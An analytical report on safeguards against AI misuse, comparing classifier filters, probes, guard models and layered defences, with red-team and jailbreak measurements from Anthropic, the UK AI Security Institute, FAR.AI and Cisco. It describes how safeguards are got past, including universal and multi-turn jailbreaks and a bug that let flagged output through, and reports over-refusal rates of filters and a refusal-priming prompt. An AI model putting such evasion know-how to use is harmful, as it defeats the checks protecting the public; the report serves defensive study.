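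Anthropic had earlier tried a much stricter prototype filter covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It invited 405 people to attack the filter, and roughly 183 actively took part. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on this, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. No single report contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. The best participant got six fully detailed answers across all their reports.

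This result is impressive, but the prototype was impractical because it refused about 44% of Claude's ordinary traffic. An improved version covering the same weapons refused only about 1.7% and did better on a sample of the red teamers' prompts, though they had written those prompts to attack the prototype. The test also showed that the software around a classifier needs checking. Anthropic traced one apparent universal jailbreak to a bug that let text through after the output classifier had flagged it.

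### The cheaper second version

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported red-team results for a version tuned for practical use. It kept the original design of separate input and output classifiers but refused only 0.073% of production traffic. Red teamers found four jailbreaks, taking an average of 27 hours each, that got answers to all eight test questions with half the detail an unprotected model would give. The prototype's clean record had probably depended partly on how much ordinary traffic it refused.

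The team first replaced the input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which scores the reply together with the question because a reply can look harmless by itself but not in context. This worked better but took 50% more compute to run.

Most of the compute savings came from checking in stages. In the final design, a linear probe monitors every exchange. A probe is a simple formula applied to the main model's internal activations, the numbers it computes anyway while writing a reply, so it adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that such a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a larger classifier checks the exchange, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block it.

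The probe can be overly sensitive because flagging an exchange only sends it to the larger classifier for a second check. Of all traffic, the probe flagged about 5.5% and the system refused 0.05%. A single-stage filter as sensitive as the probe would have blocked roughly a hundred times as many exchanges.

| Design | Running cost (original = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty programme | Production traffic refused |
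| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a large one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a large classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0 | 0.050% |

A "high-risk vulnerability" here is an attack that gets the protected model to answer more than five of the eight questions with half the detail an unprotected model would give. Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design and found one, which took 30 hours.

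The reduction in compute is the strongest result. The refusal rate improved less than Cunningham and colleagues suggest by comparing their 0.05% with the 2025 paper's 0.38%, which came from a different classifier, with a different constitution, on different traffic. Their own implementation of the older design had a refusal rate of 0.073%, and their final design refuses slightly more than the two intermediate ones.

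The evidence that the final design is harder to break is also weaker than the table suggests. At the original design's rate, 198,000 queries would turn up 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, but they would turn up one or none about 12% of the time by chance, if the queries are treated as independent, which is generous. The questions, the rewards and the model behind the filter also changed between tests. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that outside experts found universal jailbreaks the bounty programme had missed. These worked against the version with a small and a large exchange classifier, though finding them took substantial effort and automated tools.

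An attack that gets past the filter may also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks like those that had beaten the original design on a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of them correctly, but only 32% under one attack and 49% under the other. The difference between the two attacks worried the team, because an attacker who keeps looking may find a method that reduces accuracy less.

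### Why strict filters stay narrow

If one filter can do this for chemical weapons, a developer might want twenty of them, for fraud, malware, stalking and so on. The obstacle is arithmetic. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day and 100 of them are malicious attempts of the kind a filter looks for. The filter detects 95% of these and wrongly stops 0.1% of the rest:

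correct catches = 0.95 × 100 = 95

false alarms = 0.001 × 9,999,900 ≈ 10,000

The safeguard makes the right decision 99.9% of the time, but fewer than 1% of the conversations it stops are malicious, because malicious conversations are very rare.

With twenty such filters, each for a different subject and each making its mistakes independently, a harmless conversation has to pass all twenty. The share wrongly stopped is

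1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.0198

or about 198,000 conversations a day. If the filters all tripped over the same conversations, the total would stay near 10,000, so the true figure depends on how much their mistakes overlap. But each new filter can only keep the total the same or make it worse.

The safeguard in this example interrupts about 105 conversations for each misuse it catches. At the hypothetical $20 of lost time per person used earlier, that costs roughly $2,100, which is trivial for stopping a nerve agent but far too much for stopping a spam email. A less intrusive general policy makes more sense outside the few subjects where misuse could be catastrophic.

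Better filters raise fewer false alarms. Anthropic's final design refused 0.05% of conversations, which for the same chatbot would be about 5,000 a day, including those it was right to stop. Its low running cost also removes another reason for having only one filter. The false alarms would still fall mainly on people who work closest to the forbidden subject.

### Why biology is easier to fence off than cybersecurity

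Both of Anthropic's papers test classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but neither tests one for cyberattacks. Any comparison between the two domains therefore has to be inferred from how the filters work, though there are good reasons to expect cybersecurity to be harder to safeguard.

A domain-specific safeguard depends partly on someone being able to list what it should block. The chemical-weapons constitution borrows its list of substances from an international treaty. The dangerous part of a biological weapons project also involves particular organisms and steps that few people ever need. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are right that most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would concern ordinary synthetic biology, and a narrow filter lets those questions through and targets the distinctive steps. Cybersecurity has no comparable list, because the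 knowledge needed to attack software is mostly the same knowledge needed to repair it.

The impact of false positives also depends on how many legitimate users ask questions close to the prohibited ones. The 26% false-positive rate on graduate-level chemistry questions is tolerable for a general chatbot because few users ask them. A similar rate on questions about software flaws would constantly affect programmers and system administrators. Anthropic chose to block a large part of low-risk security work on Fable 5, which shows how easily a safety margin affects legitimate users in this field.

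Weapons projects are also long, which makes an imperfect filter more useful. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which a non-expert must complete a number of steps in a row. A fully detailed answer gives a 95% chance of completing a step, and a half-detailed answer gives 50%. They assume that an attacker facing the classifiers gets full detail 60% of the time and half detail the rest of the time, based on their most successful red teamer. The average chance per step is then

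0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

For a task of five steps, the chance of finishing falls from 77% without the filter to 27% with it. For a task of 50 steps, Sharma and colleagues estimate a reduction of about five orders of magnitude. The model doesn't account for people retrying failed steps or asking follow-up questions, so nobody should take the 50-step estimate literally. But the direction is plausible, because a filter that lets some answers through can still ruin a long project, whereas someone who wants one working piece of malicious code may need only one answer.

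However, *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guard models, which are models built or configured to flag unsafe content, and found that many scored higher on cybersecurity than on any other domain. Its harmless examples are harmful ones rewritten to reverse the intent, so the difference is visible in the text. High scores on this benchmark don't carry over to real requests from penetration testers and intruders, which can be identical.

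### Purpose-built guards against general models

General models can detect misuse better than specialised detectors, although Anthropic's results might suggest that the specialised detector always wins. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) compared five guard products with six general-purpose models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They simply asked the general models whether each prompt was harmful. The test had 990 plain prompts, ranging from harmless to harmful, and more than 5,000 disguised ones. On an overall score where 1 is perfect, the general models got between 0.825 and 0.926, and the guard products got between 0.646 and 0.820. The best guard product, NVIDIA's NeMo, was itself a general model (GPT-3.5) with an elaborate prompt.

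All six general models detected every harmful prompt about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Of the specialised products, Lakera Guard detected 63%, LangKit 20%, and LLM Guard and Prompt Guard none. Mariaccia and colleagues think several products had learned to recognise the form of familiar jailbreaks but had little ability to interpret a prompt's meaning, so they missed dangerous questions asked in plain words.

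This conflicts with Anthropic's findings less than it seems to. The losing products specialised in detecting misuse, but on all subjects. Anthropic's classifiers are general language models further trained on one subject, an approach Mariaccia and colleagues consider consistent with their own conclusion. They couldn't test the classifiers because Anthropic hadn't made them available. Sharma and colleagues ran something close to the missing comparison. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as the filter, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and then with 32 worked examples. The purpose-trained classifiers, built from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, blocked more jailbreaks than any of these, added fewer refusals and cost less to run. A filter seems to need a capable model as its base, and narrow training improves on it, though so far only Anthropic has evaluated its classifiers.

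False alarms are another reason a developer can't simply use GPT-4 to screen every conversation. Its false-positive rate in the benchmark was 1.5%, the lowest of any general model except DeepSeek V3. At 10 million harmless conversations a day, that rate would produce 150,000 false alarms daily.

Mariaccia and colleagues also found that models often answer a prompt even though they classify it as harmful when asked to judge it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the prompts it classified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. Running a second copy of the same model as a judge could catch some of these prompts without any domain-specific work, which is one reason to improve the universal safeguard first.

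Kang and colleagues' benchmark complicates the case for general models. It draws more than 100,000 examples from over 150 policy documents in eight domains. It scores guards by F1, which combines the share of unsafe content a guard catches with the share of flagged content that is actually unsafe, and a perfect score is 100.

| Guard model | Finance | Law | Education | Code generation | Cybersecurity |
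| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 90.4 | 80.2 | 80.0 | 63.8 | 85.0 |
| MDJudge 2 (OpenSafetyLab) | 76.9 | 65.6 | 77.9 | 56.5 | 89.1 |
| GPT-4o as a guard | 85.9 | 71.0 | 62.9 | 49.0 | 83.9 |
| LlamaGuard 4 (Meta) | 58.5 | 56.6 | 33.5 | 39.0 | 83.5 |
| LlamaGuard 3 8B (Meta) | 49.6 | 44.2 | 28.6 | 13.8 | 81.6 |
| Azure Content Safety (Microsoft) | 0.0 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 0.3 | 3.3 |

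GPT-4o came first on social media but lost to IBM's much smaller guard model in all five of the domains shown. Newer or larger models don't reliably do better either. LlamaGuard 4 scored lower than LlamaGuard 2 on law, education, code generation and cybersecurity. The benchmark has no biology section, so it does not test the domain where filters matter most. Its results do show that a guard's score in one domain is a poor predictor of its score in another. A developer who relies on one general guard for every domain may have a gap as serious as LlamaGuard 3's on code, where it scored 13.8.

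### When a second layer adds little

Developers often defend imperfect safeguards by pointing out that they use several. If one layer misses 10% of attacks and another also misses 10%, the two together should miss only 1%. That is true only if the layers fail independently. In general, for layers that miss shares *p₁* and *p₂* of the same set of attacks, the share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

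where ρ is the correlation between their failures. With both at 10%, independence (ρ = 0) gives 1%. A correlation of 0.6 gives 6.4%. If both layers miss exactly the same attacks (ρ = 1), the answer is 10%, and the second layer has bought nothing.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tried to measure this in an August 2026 study, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model with weak safety training, and ran an automated attack that adapted to each safeguard in turn. They also counted how often each arrangement refused 100 harmless prompts written to resemble the 100 harmful ones.

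| Safeguard | Adapted attacks that succeeded | Matched harmless prompts refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 74% | 8% |
| Prompt that primes the model to refuse | 75% | 39% |
| Probe on the model's middle layer | 73% | 26% |
| Vote over several altered copies of the prompt | 65% | 20% |
| Separate 8-billion-parameter guard model | 3% | 26% |
| Six safeguards, without the guard model | 57% | 82% |
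| All seven safeguards | 2% | 83% |

The priming prompt is a pure blanket safeguard, an instruction that makes the model more likely to refuse on any subject. The study found no sign that it stopped any of the adapted attacks, but false refusals rose from 8% to 39%. On a separate set of 400 harmless prompts, chosen because models tend to refuse them, the refusal rate rose from 16% to 86%. The instruction did help against weaker attacks. Success fell from 32% to 13% when the attacker reused one fixed jailbreak without adapting it, and from 7% to 3% when the attacker simply asked.

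The guard model provided almost all of the protection against attacks. Adding the other six safeguards to it lowered the rate of successful attacks from 3% to 2%, a difference that could be due to chance, and raised false refusals from 26% to 83%. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested four pairs of the weaker safeguards, and none did better than its stronger member alone. All six weaker safeguards together did do better than the best of them alone, lowering the rate of successful attacks from 65% to 57%.

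The safeguards often failed together, but mostly because of the model and the requests, not necessarily because they share a blind spot. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack twice with no safeguard, the two runs succeeded on much the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards had a correlation clearly above that. Some harmful answers are easy to get out of Vicuna whatever safeguard is used, and this explained about 71% of the shared failures among the weaker safeguards. On Llama 2, a model with stronger safety training, it explained about 34%.

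The study's models are small and old, and several of its safeguards were so lenient that they rarely triggered. Its results are therefore not a fair measure of what OpenAI or Anthropic deploys. Its finding that testing safeguards separately can mispredict how they perform together carries over better. Combining separate measurements of the six weaker safeguards would have predicted that 47% of attacks get through, but 57% did. For all seven, the same method would have predicted 60% false refusals, but the rate was 83%, because the assembled system refused 23 harmless prompts that no single safeguard had refused. Even the guard model's strength depended on the attacker. Another type of automated attack got through 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search effort.

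Cunningham and colleagues offer the best evidence that adding a layer can improve protection. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, the probe and the larger classifier made less similar mistakes than two separate classifiers did, and together they let through fewer attacks than either alone. This is plausibly because the probe uses the main model's internal activations, which a separate classifier does not have access to. The test probably overstates the benefit somewhat, because nobody had adapted the attacks to the combination and the team chose the weights on the same data it used for scoring. The 1,736 hours of live red teaming are a useful check because those participants attacked the assembled system.

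Anthropic's stages also handle alarms differently from the seven-layer stack. Any one safeguard in Alotaibi and Ahmed's system could block a prompt, so every false alarm blocked a harmless prompt. When Anthropic's probe flags an exchange, the system checks it more closely, and most flagged exchanges go through. Adding layers this way makes the system cheaper to run without stopping many more legitimate users.

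### A domain policy under a general one

In the systems described so far, a domain safeguard can only add restrictions. The general policy applies to everyone, and the classifier blocks additional requests. But a hospital or a games studio often needs a model that is more open on one subject and no less safe on the rest.

*Beyond Static Alignment* (Si, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design called PACT, which combines a fixed global policy with a policy written by each customer. The global policy covers the gravest risks, such as child abuse and violent extremism, and developers train it into the model. Customers write their own policies in the prompt, where they define risk categories and choose whether the model should comply, refuse, or guide the user towards something constructive in each. The model checks the global policy first. If a request falls under one of the global categories,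 the model never complies and never consults the customer's policy. A medical chatbot could therefore discuss the pharmacology of opioids in detail and still refuse to help with a weapon.

Si and colleagues trained PACT, an 8-billion-parameter model, this way on about 573,000 examples. With only the global policy in force, 95.9% of its answers on five public safety benchmarks counted as safe, compared with 70.8% for the model they started from and 97.6% for gpt-oss-120b, a far larger open-weight model from OpenAI. PACT scored higher than gpt-oss-120b on a measure that rewards both safety and helpfulness, because the larger model mostly gave flat refusals. The scoring favours PACT, since the team trained it to offer guidance and the graders, all of them language models, give credit for guidance.

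Unlike a filter, the design lets a customer reduce false refusals in one field without weakening the rules on child abuse or terrorism. But the global policy is less secure than the team's term "non-overridable" suggests, because both it and the customer's policy depend on the same model correctly labelling the request before it answers. A jailbreak that made the model mislabel a request would get past the global policy, and the customer's policy might then permit the answer. With a separate classifier, an attacker would have to fool a second model too.

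## How long does it take an expert to get past each kind of safeguard?

Testers have tried to measure how hard each safeguard is to get past, using either the hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak or the cost of an automated search. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, getting past one well-defended model's safeguards took about five hours for harmful biology requests and about ten minutes for other harmful requests.

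### Tests of models released in 2026

The newest comparison between companies, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), measures how much money an attacker would have to spend to get past a model's safeguards. FAR.AI, a Berkeley research nonprofit, ran the same automated attacks on four models, using harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. FAR.AI called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the requests in a domain, then calculated what an attacker with its toolkit would have to spend to find one.

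| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
| --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) | $58 for all domains, $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | None found; probably over $14,000 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | None found; probably over $14,000 if one exists |

The two strong results are less reassuring than they look. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, the toolkit contained roughly 1,500 attacks, compiled largely from public material, and FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, says this is not the hardest possible test. If those attacks were a random sample of what the toolkit can produce, zero successes would still be compatible with a success rate of up to about 1 in 500. A person who learns from each failure should do better than the toolkit. FAR.AI found that expertise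 increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models.

GPT-5.6 did much worse against human experts. According to the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card, the safety report published with the model, the UK AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks worked for long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing exploits, and the jailbroken model seemed to lose none of its skill on public tests of attack ability. OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks that the Institute reported, but the Institute expected further red teaming to find similar ones.

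OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of Nvidia A100-equivalent GPU time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which would take a single A100 chip about 80 years.

These results are compatible because FAR.AI and the Institute simulated different attackers. FAR.AI's toolkit of mostly known attacks tests whether the developer has fixed known vulnerabilities, and OpenAI apparently had. It simulates a persistent amateur who copies other people's jailbreaks. The Institute's experts look for new vulnerabilities, as a well-resourced group would.

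Some users may not need a jailbreak. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* includes a test of the model's biology safeguards after its limited release. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of the safe prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, whereas the best models refuse over 90%. Part of the gap may be a disagreement over policy, since SecureBio decided which prompts were high-risk and OpenAI might have meant to allow some of them. But if SecureBio's labels are right, an expert could get answers to about a third of the high-risk prompts without spending any time on a jailbreak. That share falls well below FAR.AI's threshold of three quarters of the requests in a domain, so a test using that threshold would miss the problem.

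In December 2026, the Institute also published how long AI models took to break into a simulated company network with the models' safeguards switched off. These times measure the models' capability rather than the strength of their safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168, while the older GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours, at a cost of $429. The network had no human defenders, and the Institute did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

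### The same model on biology and on everything else

The best evidence on what each kind of safeguard contributes comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which published it in December 2025 after two years of tests in which its experts posed as attackers. They looked for a universal jailbreak that would extract forbidden information about as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would give. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Xander Davies on his team's work at the Institute, gives approximate times for several of the comparisons.

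| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two models released six months apart, both attacked on biology | 10 minutes (earlier model) | Over 7 hours (later model) |
| Recent models from different providers, both attacked on biology | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| One model attacked on different subjects | About 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | About 5 hours (biology) |

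The roughly fortyfold rise in six months, the most quoted of these results, shows that developers can make an expert's job much harder, but it doesn't show which safeguard was responsible. Between the two releases, several companies improved their safety training, added real-time monitoring and got faster at finding and fixing universal jailbreaks. The comparison between providers has the same problem, because companies differ in their general training as well as in their protections for biology.

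Comparing subjects within one model removes most of these differences, because the model's ability, its general policy and the attacking team stay the same. Biology took about 30 times as long as the other subjects. So against an expert, nearly all of the five hours seems to come from the safeguards the developer added for biology, with the general safeguards adding about ten minutes.

Davies attributes the difference to dedicated investment in a narrow set of requests, which can mean extra training as well as separate classifiers. Comparing general protection with biology protection therefore doesn't show how much of the difference comes from training and how much from filters. The Institute also didn't report testing the biology protections on a model without refusal training, so the five hours reflect both layers together and don't show how long the biology layer would last by itself.

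The UK AI Security Institute also acknowledges that some subjects may be easier to defend than others, so the same investment in cybersecurity safeguards might delay an expert by much less than five hours.

There is also very little data. Suppose each time came from a single search, and the expert had the same chance of success in every minute. Two equally hard targets would then produce a gap of at least 30 to 1, in the expected direction, with probability

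1 / (1 + 30) ≈ 3%

The pattern could therefore be due to chance, but that is unlikely. It is even less likely because the Institute often found jailbreaks much more easily outside biology, so the pattern doesn't depend on one model, though the exact ratio isn't reliable.

Coverage was also uneven within subjects. The Institute's testers found that some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak, even in a category the developer had tried to protect. SecureBio's result for GPT-5.6 Sol looks like a later example.

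Public claims about jailbreaks conflict because safeguards are harder to get past on some subjects than on others. A company can truthfully report that a model resisted serious attempts to extract biological weapons information, and within days users can post genuine screenshots of the same model producing vile output on another subject. Davies expects this whenever a developer concentrates its defences on a subset of requests.

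### Capability barely predicts robustness

A developer might hope to avoid all this work by waiting for better models, since a model that understands more should also be better at recognising attempts to trick it. According to Davies, people expected something like this when he entered the field.

The UK AI Security Institute checked whether more capable models are harder to attack, using attacks from a public competition that it ran with Gray Swan AI, an AI security company. It compared how often the attacks succeeded against each model with the model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. More capable models tended to be slightly harder to attack, but differences in GPQA scores accounted for just under 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The effect was much smaller than the fortyfold change between the two biology tests.

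The Institute credits the effort and resources companies put into developing, testing and deploying defences. Companies also choose which of their systems get the most advanced protection. A more capable system can even be easier to attack if the developer doesn't improve its defences too, because the main model may be able to follow an exchange that a weaker monitoring model cannot.

Capability may still matter despite the weak correlation. GPQA tests knowledge of science, which is a rough measure of the ability to detect a trick, and rough measures make any real relationship look weaker. But developers can't assume that the next model will be safer merely because it is more capable. This matters especially for universal policies, which depend most heavily on the model's own judgement.

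### What changes when the user keeps trying

Most public safety tests send a model one harmful prompt and check the reply, but a determined user will keep trying. In *Proprietary Problems*, a study for the technology company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models, whose parameters the public can't download, with both single prompts and longer conversations. In the single-turn test, each model received 2,006 separate prompts. The multi-turn test used 6,986 attacks across 1,456 conversations, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies.

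Depending on the model, 2.2% to 64.9% of attacks succeeded in the single-turn test and 7.9% to 88.3% in the multi-turn test. The models ranked very differently in the two tests.

| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
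| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 65% | 31% |

Nova 2 Lite and the non-reasoning version of Grok had nearly the same rates on single prompts but ranked at opposite ends of the multi-turn test. Someone choosing between them using the usual single-prompt benchmarks would have missed this difference. For eight of the 15 models, the rates on the two tests differed by more than 15 percentage points.

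The results also fit the Institute's finding on capability. Multi-turn attacks succeeded 25% of the time against OpenAI's flagship GPT-5.4, compared with 12% and 13% against its smaller versions, Mini and Nano. By contrast, the success rate against Grok was 88% with its reasoning mode off and 43% with it on. In this mode, the model works through a problem before it answers, which may help in ways that greater size doesn't automatically.

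"Success" means something much broader here than in the Institute's tests. Cisco's evaluation system marked an attack as successful if it achieved the attacker's objective, and Conley and Chang used those marks without regrading them. The objectives included getting hate speech, profanity or specialised advice out of a model, or making it reveal its hidden instructions. A swear word could therefore count as much as a piece of malware, so Gemini's 73% is not the chance of getting help with a weapon. Cisco had also chosen many of the prompts because they tended to work, so the percentages don't estimate how often models produce such outputs in ordinary use.

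The gap between the single-turn and multi-turn results may not be due to persistence alone. A user who is allowed several turns can always send the single-turn prompt and then stop, so extra turns can't make that user less successful. Yet success against all three Amazon models fell in the multi-turn test, by as much as 35 points. The two tests must therefore differ in something besides the number of turns, most likely in the requests or in how Cisco counted attempts. That difference probably also affects the models whose rates rose, so GPT-5.4's ninefold increase is not a clean measure of the effect of persistence.

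Small differences in the multi-turn ranking mean little, though the gap between 8% and 88% is meaningful. Each model faced about 466 attacks on average, in fewer than 100 conversations, and attacks within one conversation are not independent. Claude Opus 4.5 at 11% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 14% may well be equally robust.

The most important detail for comparing general and domain-specific safeguards is that Conley and Chang tested base models, without the content filters and other controls that a finished product may add. Their study is therefore mostly evidence about refusal training. A noticeable share of adaptive attacks succeeded against even the best of these models.

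SC Media reports that Cisco concludes protection has to move outside the model, to monitoring and to guardrails that operate while the model runs. This conclusion suits Cisco's business, since it sells security products, but it is still reasonable. The Institute, which has nothing to sell, also found that the big improvements came from deliberate investment in defences, including separate classifiers. In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Chang says that guardrails reduce risk without eliminating it.

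### What an hour of expert time leaves out

Davies calls the time his team needs "a pretty rough metric" and says the team is working on better ones. One difficulty is that the testers are a few specialists who spend their working days looking for new attacks. They also work with the developers' agreement, so they presumably don't worry about losing an account or attracting the police, whereas a criminal has to.

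The estimate also depends on whose hours are counted. In the red teaming of Anthropic's lower-compute classifier, the person who found the one serious vulnerability needed 30 hours, but all the participants together spent nearly 60 times as long. The first figure covers only a successful attacker, so the total is a better guide to how much effort a crowd of would-be attackers would spend for each success.

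A jailbroken answer isn't necessarily useful. The UK AI Security Institute's comparison of 10 minutes with over 7 hours measured compliance, which is how often the model answered requests it had been trained to refuse. The Institute warns that compliance may not indicate risk, since it doesn't capture whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. Its comparisons between providers and between subjects used the stricter test of accuracy. The distinction matters because a jailbreak can make a model's answers worse, as Cunningham and colleagues found. Anthropic's draft severity scale allows for this by giving a cyber jailbreak a lower score for capability gain if an expert has to pick out the few outputs that work.

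The largest omission from these times is that people can share a jailbreak. In the Institute's ten-minute result on biology, the expert used an already public weakness that someone else had found. If one person spends seven hours on a new jailbreak and 100 people use it, that works out to about four minutes each. For this reason, Anthropic scores how easily an attacker could obtain a technique separately from how much skill it takes to use. A public jailbreak gets the full score for discoverability, while one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero.

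A company that hosts its own model can fix a jailbreak once it learns of it, so the next attacker has to search for a new one. OpenAI says it reproduces reported jailbreaks, mitigates them and tests again. How much protection the seven hours provide therefore depends on how fast a discovery spreads and how fast the developer hears about it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that developers often learn of jailbreaks late or not at all. They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report jailbreaks, and most of these channels require a strict confidentiality agreement. It is unclear whether such an agreement allows a researcher to warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Other developers exclude jailbreaks from their reporting schemes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal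 jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Anthropic has since opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 that requires no confidentiality agreement, though it doesn't pay. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the same for biology and chemistry. They have a stake in this, since Gleave's organisation tests models for many developers. But their complaint affects how to read every figure in this area, because the public record probably leaves out some successful attacks. Developers also mostly grade the severity of jailbreaks themselves, by rubrics they often don't publish, and they gain from announcing that a model withstood testing.

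Hours of human work may also become a poor measure of a safeguard's strength. In February 2026, the Institute (AISI) announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An expert with such a tool and an expert without one could take very different amounts of time to break the same safeguard. The money spent or the number of queries would be easier to compare, provided the tester also states what tools the attacker had. Davies does not expect defenders to gain a permanent lead. In two years of testing, his team answered each improvement in safeguards with more sophisticated attacks, and he thinks developers are a long way from stopping dedicated adversaries.

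## How much harm does the delay prevent?

A safeguard that delays an attacker by five hours prevents harm only if the delay makes the attacker give up, run out of time or fail. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) proposes a way to estimate how often that happens. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system stays below a stated level. The paper's example is for a hypothetical developer whose model, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm.

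### From hours to harm

Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. They count an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. Their model needs seven inputs.

| Input | Meaning | Who supplies it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *a* | Attempts expected per year | Experts on the threat |
| *D* | Expected damage per successful attempt | Experts on the threat |
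| *f*(*t*) | How the time people will spend on an attempt is distributed | Experts on the threat |
| *p*ₙₒₙₑ(*t*) | Chance of success after time *t* without the AI | Experts on the threat |
| *p*ₚᵣₑ(*t*) | The same chance with an AI that has no safeguards | Experts, using tests of the AI's capabilities |
| *Q* | Harmful requests a person makes per day with that AI | Experts, using the same tests |
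| *E*(*r*) | Total time needed to get *r* requests past the safeguards | Red teamers |

The yearly risk without the AI is the number of attempts, times the damage per success, times the average chance of success:

Rₙₒₙₑ = aD ∫ pₙₒₙₑ(t) f(t) dt

The risk with a safeguarded AI has the same form, and the uplift U is the difference between the two:

Rₚₒₛₜ = aD ∫ pₚₒₛₜ(t) f(t) dt

U = Rₚₒₛₜ − Rₙₒₙₑ

(The published formula for the risk without the AI contains *p*ₚᵣₑ, apparently a misprint, since the definitions call for *p*ₙₒₙₑ.)

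The safeguard enters through one more equation, which stretches out the time an attempt takes:

pₚₒₛₜ(r/Q + E(r)) = pₚᵣₑ(r/Q)

Suppose a novice who makes two requests a day to an unprotected AI has a 3% chance of success after 60 days. If getting those 120 requests past safeguards adds 30 days, the novice reaches 3% on day 90. The delay keeps someone who would quit after 70 days from reaching 3%, but not someone willing to spend 100 days. In this model, safeguards reduce risk only by making the work take longer than some people will tolerate.

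The equation gives odd results for very strong safeguards. If getting past them took ten years, the equation would put everyone's chance of success near zero, which is worse than they could do with a search engine. Real people would carry on without the AI, so their chance shouldn't fall far below *p*ₙₒₙₑ. Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false, including perhaps the one that causes this error, that people keep making the same requests in the same order. They argue that a developer can compensate by choosing the inputs cautiously enough.

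To measure *E*(*r*), the developer gives red teamers a set of harmful requests and records how many they fulfil over time. It grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give. Account bans need a separate test, because a red teamer who keeps losing accounts spends little time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer therefore only records when the system would have banned someone. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and the developer adds that time to the first team's results.

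### Why one jailbreak should not last a whole project

Experts need hours to find a jailbreak, which is little time compared with a project that takes months. A project of 60 eight-hour days takes 480 hours. If the attacker spends five hours finding a universal jailbreak for biology and it works until the end, the safeguard makes the project about 1% longer. If the developer closed each jailbreak within a day and the attacker had to spend five hours finding a new one every morning, the safeguard would add 300 hours, making the project 63% longer.

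By the same arithmetic, general safeguards that an expert gets past in ten minutes add less delay. Ten minutes every morning adds up to ten hours over the project, an extra 2%. A novice would need far longer than an expert to get past either kind of safeguard, and later searches might get quicker with practice or slower as the easy weaknesses disappear. But repairing a safeguard can only multiply the delay it already causes, so repair adds more delay when the safeguard is domain-specific and takes longer to get past.

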